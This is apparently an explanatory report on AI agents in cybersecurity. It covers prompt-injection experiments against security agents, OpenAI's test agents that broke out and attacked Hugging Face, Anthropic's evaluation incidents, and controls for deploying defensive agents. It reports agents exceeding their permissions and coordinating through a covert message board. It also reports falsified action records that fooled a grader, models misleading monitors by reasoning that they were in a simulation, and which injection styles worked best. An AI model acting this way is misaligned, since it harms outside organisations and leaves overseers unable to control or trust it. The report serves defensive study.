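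Investigators can also wrongly conclude that an agent was involved. They sometimes infer this from an attack's speed, but a well-written conventional script can be fast too. Greig cites a Reuters report that incident response firms saw between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, but that figure covers all breaches and doesn't measure how many involved AI. Google's count of previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026, but it doesn't separate out the cases that involved AI either.

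The record shows that agents carry out many steps of real intrusions and that this became much more common in late 2026, but it is not enough to estimate what share of all attacks agents carry out or how often they succeed.

### Defences that still work

Existing defences still stop known techniques, but defenders have less time to apply them. CISA recommends several layers of protection because an attacking agent that fails by one route can quickly try others.

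Exploit_agent makes fast patching more important because it starts its search when a patch is released. An organisation that waits for a monthly maintenance day may give attackers weeks to use an exploit that took them a day to write. CISA advises organisations that cannot patch quickly to consider taking the system offline or protecting it in another way.

The FBI warns that agents quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. A security team that works down a generic list of the most severe flaws might leave all of them in place. The FBI recommends first fixing weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems or sensitive data, even if each looks minor by itself.

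Patching does not protect against stolen passwords or flaws that nobody has reported to the software's maker. Organisations can reduce both problems by cutting the systems and functions attackers can reach to the minimum that people need for their work. Zorz reports that Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, calls this approach "defensive minimalism".

Roth argues that small or unusual organisations used to benefit from attackers' limited time. A skilled person would rarely examine a minor company's forgotten website or old custom software, but an agent can do so cheaply. Removing the forgotten website eliminates that risk. Removing software that employees still use is harder, and an organisation may not learn that someone needed it until it is gone.

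**Segmentation** means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. It would limit a human intruder, an ARTEX agent or a self-spreading worm in much the same way. The Toronto test network had no such divisions. An office printer usually has no reason to connect to a payroll server, and blocking that connection removes a route an agent might find.

Segmentation could also deprive a worm of computing power. If the rest of the network cannot reach the few machines with suitable GPUs, copies of the worm elsewhere have to get their decisions from outside the network, over a connection that defenders can block. A company whose employees all have powerful GPUs would benefit less from this.

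CISA extends least privilege beyond employees to the accounts that software uses. A public-facing system should be able to reach only the internal resources it needs. Narrower permissions can limit what an intruder does with a stolen identity, though they would not necessarily have prevented the theft of application identities in the ConnectWise attack.

The FBI reports that attackers are increasingly taking over service accounts and access tokens, whose activity blends in with normal business, instead of installing malware. Patching does not stop these intruders because their credentials are valid, so defenders have to cancel the credentials and issue new ones. The FBI also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens for specific tasks, so that a stolen token expires even if nobody notices the theft. Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication also makes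 stolen employee passwords less useful.

Revocation helps only if it happens quickly. Roth, quoted by Zorz, observes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can take an hour. If an agent needs less than three hours to gain privileged access, that hour is a large part of the time available. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who may carry out containment and to test the actions before an attack. The FBI goes further and wants the most important containment actions to run automatically.

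All of this depends on noticing the attack. The Italian team warns that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic. This is consistent with reports that these tools are noisy, because hundreds of ordinary-looking logins in quick succession stand out. Defenders therefore need logs from across the network in one place to see the sequence. CISA recommends storing them on a separate, protected system, since an intruder with administrative control of a machine may be able to alter the logs kept on it.

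## How can a defender's own agent cause harm?

A defensive agent can do damage while it is still working for its owner. An outsider can steer it by planting text in the material it reads. The agent can exceed its permissions to help it finish a task. It can also do what its owner intended and still disrupt a network, as a worm that repaired Windows computers did in 2003.

Researchers have measured in experiments how often steering works. The best evidence of agents exceeding their permissions comes from accidents in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well models could attack. Some of the usual safeguards were deliberately switched off for those tests, and none of the agents was a defensive product that a company had installed.

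### Why prompt injection is hard to exclude

A security agent can't refuse to open messages from strangers, as an office assistant could, because its job is to examine what strangers send. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that attackers write much of a security log themselves. When an attacker tries to break into a website, the log records the web addresses they requested and the usernames they tried. If the attacker puts a message to the agent in one of those fields, the company's own logging system delivers it to the agent along with the evidence of the attack.

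Programmers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects input such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the input. A language model has no such separation, because its instructions and the logs reach it as one sequence of text.

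Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to give priority to its real instructions. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that these measures try to separate instructions from untrusted text in a technology that does not inherently distinguish them. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency as saying that these attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The Record reports that the NCSC also noted one proposed solution, but its own author accepted that it would severely limit what agents could do.

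### How often does it work?

Pandey and Bhujang used GPT-4o mini, a small and now rather old model, as a security analyst. They gave it artificial logs and added a misleading message to each malicious one. With no defences, the messages worked in 26.6% of cases on average. The best defence overall, which limited the model to a few set answers, reduced this to 11.8%.

These averages understate the risk, because they include types of message that almost never worked, and a competent attacker would use the others. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. False claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time with no defences and 33% of the time with the defence that was best overall. With a simpler defence, which labelled the log fields as untrusted data, they succeeded only 15% of the time.

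Summaries were the weakest point. The most effective type of message distorted 96% of them with no defences and 38% with the best overall defence. The model usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless outright, so an analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to look further.

An agent that can change a network could do more immediate damage. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models that had tools for running a network. The tickets, alerts and logs that the models read contained planted text, such as false approvals and invented emergencies. Each model faced 80 attacks, for 240 trials in all.

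| Protection | Unsafe actions during attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety reminders, or marking the untrusted text | 18% to 26% |
| A second model that judges the action without seeing the untrusted text | 10% |
| A ban on all configuration changes | 5% |
| A check of each action against separate approval records | 0% |

The zero result is largely due to the test's design, because attackers could write in a ticket but could not alter the approval records, so the check only had to refuse whatever the records did not support. The more informative result is that the check also let every legitimate change through, whereas the general ban blocked them all. Shayoni and colleagues tested one action at a time, so their results don't cover cases where a harmless lookup returns a malicious message that affects a later step. A check on actions also wouldn't stop a model from writing a misleading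 summary.

Larger models resist indirect prompt injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The agents were doing general office, coding and web tasks, not security work. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer. Every model failed sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

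Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker usually knows much less but can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. Very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 100 would almost always have succeeded, so the model seems to withstand some attacks however often they are repeated.

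The rates have continued to fall. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser.

Even a 2% success rate could be too high for a security agent, because an attacker can easily repeat the attempt. Scanning a company's website creates thousands of log entries, and each could carry instructions to the agent. But failed attempts leave evidence. Honest visitors don't write instructions to an AI agent in a username field, so a defender who searches for such text may catch the attacker sooner.

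None of these experiments tested attacks on a security agent in a working network, so they don't measure how often one would be misled there. The damage would depend on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can disable accounts, for example, might lock out the people investigating the intrusion.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Agents can also break the rules without an attacker misleading them. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain secret text. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service for downloading software, and over the weekend of 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

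METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

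Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. It first noticed the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts its security alerts, which is also evidence that defensive AI can be useful.

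Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how they would be graded. The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI (2026) and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) initially gave similar explanations, saying that the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solution. But the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags two days before the break-in, within hours of setting up the message board.

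OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of this improved the agents' scores. Many of them were working on tasks that may have had no proper solution, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

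Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One hesitated over running unauthorised code there, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in.

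This is very close to prompt injection, except that the misleading message came from another of OpenAI's own agents. A company that runs several defensive agents could have the same problem if one agent reaches a bad conclusion and the others accept it as an instruction.

### The precautions that failed

OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block risky cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. The Australian Signals Directorate stresses that the test therefore did not reflect normal deployment conditions. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal, although OpenAI ran the test itself and designed it after the event.

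OpenAI also had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate benefits from hindsight too.

Staff had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a message board but decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the download service caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know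 about the board or understand its significance. The evaluations resumed, and the agents soon made a new board.

OpenAI therefore had much of the information it needed weeks in advance, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not put it together. A smaller company with one overworked security team might do no better.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI set the dates and scope of their investigation, and that the scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They had six days to review an enormous amount of text, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating, to read most of it. They say the model made errors and may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably.

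The investigators also found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained records the agents had deliberately falsified. In these cases, the agents were only running small tests of the method and were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. Still, a company that investigates its own agent after an accident can't assume the agent's record of its actions is accurate.

### Anthropic's four incidents

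After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

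All four incidents began in exercises that Irregular had built for Anthropic. Claude was instructed to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, so the models got out simply by using the connection. They ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and their instructions did not specify which systems they could attack.

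| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Went ahead after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Took credentials and reached a database at a company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
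| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |

The scale was much smaller than at Hugging Face, with seven runs in total and one agent in each. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents, conceal evidence or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. But the two affected organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything, and Anthropic took about six months to discover the earliest incident.

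In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that would have required them to stop, and had pursued the task recklessly.

The evidence for this comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through an incident and altered what they could see. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

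Both explanations are partly right. Checking that the exercises were cut off from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and the open connection would have done far less harm if the models had stopped when the evidence pointed to a real company. But models can take unauthorised actions without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 did so after the institute had given it internet access on purpose.

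Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that it was in a simulation misled the monitor as well. A check by a second model is therefore less independent if that model relies on the first model's explanation.

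Newer models still took harmful actions in testing, but less often. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so on a real network. METR is independently investigating Anthropic's incidents.

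### What the tests imply for defensive products

A company cannot use these incidents to estimate how often an installed defensive agent would exceed its permissions, because the models had instructions to attack something and most defensive agents do not. The most similar defensive agent is one used for penetration testing, which could mistake another firm's system for its client's, much as Opus 4.7 did.

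However, some of the conditions could arise in any security team. An agent may have a task it cannot complete, no acceptable way to give up and more access than anybody realised. If its goal is to get a server running again and nothing else has worked, it may try something unreasonable. Cisco Talos, a security research group, observes that an agent may destroy or expose data while still completing its task.

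### A worm that repaired computers

A well-intended agent that correctly identifies the threat can still cause damage. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, another worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It was also programmed to remove itself in 2004.

Each of those steps might have appeared in a security team's plan. But Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic overwhelmed networks, including ones where Blaster had done little harm. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy's intranet. It also restarted computers regardless of what people were using them for, and no owner had agreed to any of it.

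Vesselin Bontchev, a Bulgarian antivirus researcher, had explained nine years earlier why this was likely to go wrong. His paper *Are 'Good' Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994) collected twelve objections to researchers' proposals to use viruses for helpful jobs such as compressing files or removing other viruses.

Several of Bontchev's objections were technical. Once a virus is loose, its author can't control where it goes. Its copies use up memory and computing time. If it contains a bug, nobody can recall the copies to fix it, and it may be incompatible with software that its author never saw. Security programs would also struggle to tell helpful viruses from harmful ones. His most damaging objection was that an ordinary program could do the same jobs as a helpful virus without replicating.

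The other objections concerned people. A virus changes somebody's computer without permission, which is unethical and often illegal, and the owner may lose the software maker's support as a result. Attackers could adapt a helpful virus for their own purposes, and virus writers could use the idea to excuse their work. Users might stop trusting their machines, and the word "virus" already had a bad reputation. Bontchev did not rule out every use of replication, but he set strict conditions for it.

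### The CrowdStrike update

Unlike Welchia, CrowdStrike's Falcon security software ran with customers' permission and under the company's control, but it still caused one of the largest computer failures in history. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty Falcon update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

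The update was meant to help Falcon recognise new attacks. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis of the failure, published that August, the update made the software look for a 21st piece of data when there were only 20. An automatic checker should have rejected the update, but the checker had a bug. CrowdStrike then sent the update to all its customers at once, because it did not release this type of update in stages.

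The company withdrew the update after only 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Falcon runs deep inside Windows so that malware can't easily disable it, which is also why an error in it could crash the whole machine.

Although no AI agent chose the update, the case is relevant because a defensive agent may need similar access and may act on thousands of computers at once. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them were in organisations that other people depend on.

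### An agent that stays on its owner's network

Bontchev was writing about programs that copy themselves onto other people's computers. His objections about permission mostly disappear if an agent works only on its owner's network and the owner has approved what it does. His concerns about the bad reputation of viruses and about giving virus writers an excuse also matter much less. His argument that an ordinary program could do the same job as a virus counts in favour of such an agent, because the agent can manage many machines from one place without copying itself.

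An agent that checks every machine on a network can still waste resources and slow the network down, as Welchia did, particularly if several agents search at the same time. An agent may also still look just like an intruder when it tests passwords or connects to many computers. Other security tools might block it, or analysts might get used to ignoring that kind of activity and then miss a real attack.

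An owner can find and correct a faulty agent much more easily than the author of a virus could find and correct a faulty virus. The CrowdStrike failure shows that this may not be enough, since withdrawing the faulty update did not restart the computers it had crashed. Unlike that update, which did the same thing everywhere, an agent can check what happened to the first machine before it touches the next. But an agent is harder to test in advance than a fixed update file, because it may choose an action that nobody thought to test.

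Misuse remains a serious objection, because an outsider who steers the agent can use the permissions its owner granted. Employees may also lose trust in an agent that disables their accounts for reasons they can't understand, even if it is usually right.

The objection about control is the hardest to settle. An owner who knows where an agent is running can switch it off, which nobody could do with Welchia. This control depends on the agent staying where its owner put it. OpenAI expected its agents to stay inside their test environment, but they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not link the first intrusion to them until nine days later.

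## What should a framework for deploying defensive agents contain?

A framework for defensive agents should limit what an agent can do when it goes wrong and make somebody responsible for it. The fullest official list of controls is the May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In its summary of the guidance, CISA (2026), one of the partners, warns against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

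The agencies divide the risks into five kinds and illustrate each with an invented case:

| Kind of risk | The agencies' example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool it uses and approves payments through it. |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permission checks made when it started, so an attacker can use approvals that should have lapsed. |
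| Behaviour | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs, because a user with no authority over the logs asks it to. |
| Structure | Overloaded agents produce false results, which other agents accept and pass on. |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which of them caused the error. |

These categories overlap. The agencies classify the deleted logs as a behaviour problem, but the agent could not have deleted them if its permissions had covered only updates.

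The agencies wrote the guidance for AI agents in general, and their recommendation to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks fits security work badly. A defensive agent usually reads sensitive logs, and it may be able to disconnect machines that people need.

In July, after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate published advice that was more encouraging about defence. It called agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and recommended starting with lower-risk uses, then expanding an agent's autonomy as assurance improves. But it also referred readers back to the May guidance, which, read strictly, rules out most agents that can contain an intrusion. A company that deploys one is therefore going further than the official advice and needs stronger controls than it would need for an agent that books meetings.

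Suppose a company's monitoring tools report that an accountant's laptop has begun sending data to an unfamiliar server at night. The cause could be an intruder or a new backup program. The company has an agent that investigates such alerts and can disconnect a laptop from the network.

### Scope and permissions

The company must first write down what the agent may investigate and do. Here, the scope might let it read the laptop's security logs for the past 30 days, examine copies of suspicious files and disconnect that one laptop. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, such as a ban on contacting the unfamiliar server. Without that rule, an agent trying to trace the data might break into the server, which could belong to another of the intruder's victims.

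A careful scope also makes it harder for an agent to satisfy the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because installing them requires a restart. If the laptop agent's only goal were to close alerts quickly, it might classify every laptop as safe.

But an agent can disregard written instructions. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. A company therefore has to enforce the most important limits outside the model.

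In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) added detail on how to do this. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and "super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The agencies recommend giving agents clear rules of engagement, restricting their network access to a strict list of approved destinations where possible, and routing any traffic they need to send through a gateway that the organisation monitors. The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train and test powerful agents, but the agencies note that they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the document as voluntary and the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments in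 which developers test AI models.

If the approved list doesn't include the unfamiliar server, the laptop agent can't reach it through the gateway, whatever the model outputs. The list could still be too broad, for example if it includes a whole cloud service where the intruder rents a server.

Least privilege further limits what the agent can do. The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done. The laptop agent could receive one credential for reading the laptop's logs. If it found good evidence of an intruder, it could receive a second that could disconnect only that laptop and would expire after ten minutes. Someone who stole the first credential could not use it to shut down the company's servers.

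The company should also check the agent's permission each time the agent uses it, or the agent might still be able to read the accountant's files after the case is closed. The agent must not be able to extend its own permissions, because an expiry time has little effect if the agent can renew the credential at any time.

Companies have struggled with all of this for employees and ordinary software. NIST said in August that many of the identity problems agents create are the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST followed this in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

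An agent with narrow permissions can still make bad decisions within them. For example, an intruder could plant text in a log that leads the agent to classify a harmless laptop as dangerous and disconnect it using a valid credential.

### Isolation and outside tools

Dotterrer and colleagues endorse Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that would reduce this danger. Under this rule, an agent should not have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions all at once. The laptop agent has all three, since it reads the accountant's files, an intruder may have written some of what it reads, and it can disconnect the machine.

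The company could divide the work between two agents. One would read the files and logs but have no power to act. The other could disconnect laptops but, instead of the original text, would see only a short report with fixed fields, such as which program sent the data and how much it sent. The Five Eyes guidance similarly separates "Reader" and "Actuator" roles.

This arrangement stops an intruder from addressing the more powerful agent directly. The intruder might still mislead the first agent into filing a false report, which the second might act on. Checking the report against the company's network records, which neither agent can edit, would catch some of these errors.

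Isolation protects the rest of the network during an investigation. If the first agent opens a file that turns out to be malware, the malware should reach only a temporary machine, which the company then deletes. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. They also recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, so that agents cannot coordinate without authorisation, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board.

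An agent investigating a laptop that is still in use cannot be completely isolated, because it needs some connection to the laptop's logs. A flaw in that connection could let the agent or the malware escape, much as OpenAI's agents escaped through the company's download service. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Preparing for that would be hard for a small company, whose network probably has many of both.

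The laptop agent may also use external tools, such as a service that reports whether a server has been involved in earlier attacks. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name that resembles a legitimate one. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a well-written description could be enough to make the agent choose a malicious tool. They recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions that the organisation checks regularly.

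A list of approved tools prevents an agent from adopting an unknown tool halfway through a case, but it gives less protection if attackers compromise a tool already on the list, as they did with the Trivy scanner. Keeping each tool at a fixed version protects a company from malicious updates but also delays useful ones, including security patches.

Even a legitimate tool can return dangerous text. The reputation service might include user comments, and an attacker could write one. The agencies therefore recommend checking tools' responses for malicious instructions as well. These checks help, but no filter catches them all.

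### Logs and testing

The company needs an investigation record that the agent cannot change. The Five Eyes agencies recommend running agents in areas where they have no write access to logs, so a separate system has to record what the agent does. The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs. If the agent disconnects the wrong laptop, an analyst can compare the recorded actions with the agent's explanation.

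Problems recorded in logs can still be hard to notice. The agencies concede that agents generate very large logs, often so repetitive and loosely structured that useful information is hard to extract. Even an accurate log can be misleading. In the purchasing example, the attacker acts through a trusted agent, so the fraudulent payments appear in the log as that agent's normal work. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against other records, and NIST, NSA and CISA add that organisations should test and protect these systems too.

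Before the agent handles a real case, testers should try to make it fail. They might plant a false approval in a log, give it a laptop with an unusual but harmless backup program, or switch off the reputation service halfway through a test. The Five Eyes agencies recommend testing this way in an isolated environment first and continuing to test after deployment.

For ideas about what to test, the agencies refer organisations to OWASP, a nonprofit that lists common software risks, and to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. They warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models focus on weaknesses in models and may miss attacks that only work on agents. OWASP's separate top-ten list for agentic applications, which the agencies include as further reading, is probably a better starting point for the laptop agent.

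Tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are no others. The agencies note that a small change in wording can alter a result, and that models may behave differently during an evaluation. They conclude that gaps in current methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

Dotterrer and colleagues give two examples of misleading tests. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind systematically tuned their attacks and defeated 12 recently published defences, mostly with success rates above 90%. Other researchers reported that agents that could break into simulated networks found nothing on live company networks. A defensive agent could similarly do well in a simulator and miss a real intruder. The company should therefore use testers who change their approach when an attack fails, and include data from its own network in the tests.

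### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

The Australian Signals Directorate's July advice includes ways to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions. If an agent investigating one laptop disconnects 40, an analyst should be able to cancel its credentials immediately and reconnect the machines. The stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. A limit on how many laptops the agent can disconnect in an hour would reduce the damage even if no analyst were watching.

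Some of the agent's actions have permanent effects. Reconnecting the laptop does not help if the accountant has already missed the deadline for paying staff. If the agent restarted the machine, it may have erased evidence that existed only in memory. The agencies also recommend restoring an earlier version of the agent, which corrects its future behaviour but does not undo what it has already done.

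Stopping can also be dangerous. The May guidance calls for agents to stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. That is a safe default for most office work, but a security agent that stops at 3 a.m. may leave an intruder connected until morning. An intruder who knew the rule could try to confuse the agent to make it stop. The company should decide in advance what happens to the laptop when the agent stops. For example, a simple playbook could block the laptop's connections to outside addresses until an analyst arrives.

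NIST, NSA and CISA recommend checking and strengthening an agent's isolation after a serious failure, before letting it resume. Fixing the immediate fault may not be enough, as OpenAI found when its agents made a second message board.

### How quickly to widen an agent's autonomy

Both the May guidance and the July advice recommend increasing an agent's independence gradually. At first, the laptop agent might only collect evidence for an analyst. If its reports proved accurate, it could recommend disconnecting laptops, and later disconnect ordinary ones by itself. The company would discover many of the agent's mistakes while they could only waste an analyst's time. The agencies also advise reducing an agent's autonomy after failures and having people approve high-impact actions at every stage.

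It takes many cases to establish that an agent is reliable. An agent that makes mistakes in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of handling 300 in a row correctly, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 cases without a mistake therefore show only that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake, or more than eight years at one case a day.

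This calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. An intruder will try to create a case the agent has not seen, and a new version of the underlying model may make different mistakes. A company should therefore not treat a long clean record as proof that the agent would cope with a determined attack.

Lazer and colleagues rank AI systems on a scale of autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers requests, to 4, for one that plans, acts and learns continuously, and consider each level riskier than the last. The laptop agent would be at about level 3, because it plans and acts with little oversight. But the scale does not measure permissions. A level 3 agent that can only read logs may well be safer than a much simpler program that can disable every account in the company. Autonomy and permissions are separate choices, and a company should have evidence to support increasing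 either.

### What the company owes the people affected

A company could have all these controls and still treat the accountant badly. It also needs to act proportionately, respect the privacy of the people it monitors, avoid harming outsiders and make a named person responsible for the agent.

**Proportionate action** means choosing the mildest response that is likely to work, and causing no more harm than the threat justifies. The Five Eyes agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Least privilege also helps, because an agent that can disconnect only one laptop can't respond to a minor alert by taking the whole finance department offline.

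A company could compare expected costs. If there is a 10% chance that an intruder controls the laptop, and an intruder would do $50,000 of damage by morning, leaving it connected has an expected cost of $5,000. Disconnecting it might cost $500 in lost work, so the agent should disconnect it. The answer could change if the laptop belonged to a doctor who needed it to look up patients' allergies. None of the controls determines how to weigh a patient's safety against the company's money, so people have to decide that before the agent acts. The calculation also depends on the 10% estimate, which an intruder may be able to influence.

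Dotterrer and colleagues say that existing legal and policy frameworks do not address how to ensure proportionality when agents act very quickly. They are writing about military operations, where the law of armed conflict relies on human judgement. They also point out that agents may make fewer errors than people under stress. Agents might likewise make fewer errors than a tired analyst working at night, but this is a reason to compare the two rather than assume that the agent is better.

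**Privacy** has much weaker support. To investigate the laptop, the agent may read the accountant's browsing history and private messages, which could reveal a medical appointment or a job application. Limiting the agent to certain logs and dates reduces the intrusion, but the agencies want a detailed record of what the agent reads and does, which creates another copy of the accountant's information. A company has to add its own rules for telling employees about the monitoring, deleting the records afterwards and letting employees challenge the agent's conclusions, because none of the agencies' recommended practices covers these.

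Dotterrer and colleagues ask how much data an agent should collect about the people who work alongside it, what consent those people should give, and how to protect information about civilians that the agent picks up from its surroundings. Their claim that no domestic or international regulation currently answers these questions goes too far, because European data protection law already restricts how employers collect and use personal data. But that law does not specify exactly which files a security team's agent may open.

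**Avoiding harm to third parties** depends mostly on the written scope and the limits on network access, which should keep the agent away from the unfamiliar server. Even with both in place, the agent could wrongly report the server as malicious to a shared blocklist, and other companies may then refuse connections from an innocent business.

Outsiders also need a way to find out what happened and get help. The Five Eyes guidance doesn't recommend a practice for compensating them. NIST, NSA and CISA go further and recommend coordinating with affected parties, creating channels for outsiders to report incidents, and notifying the government.

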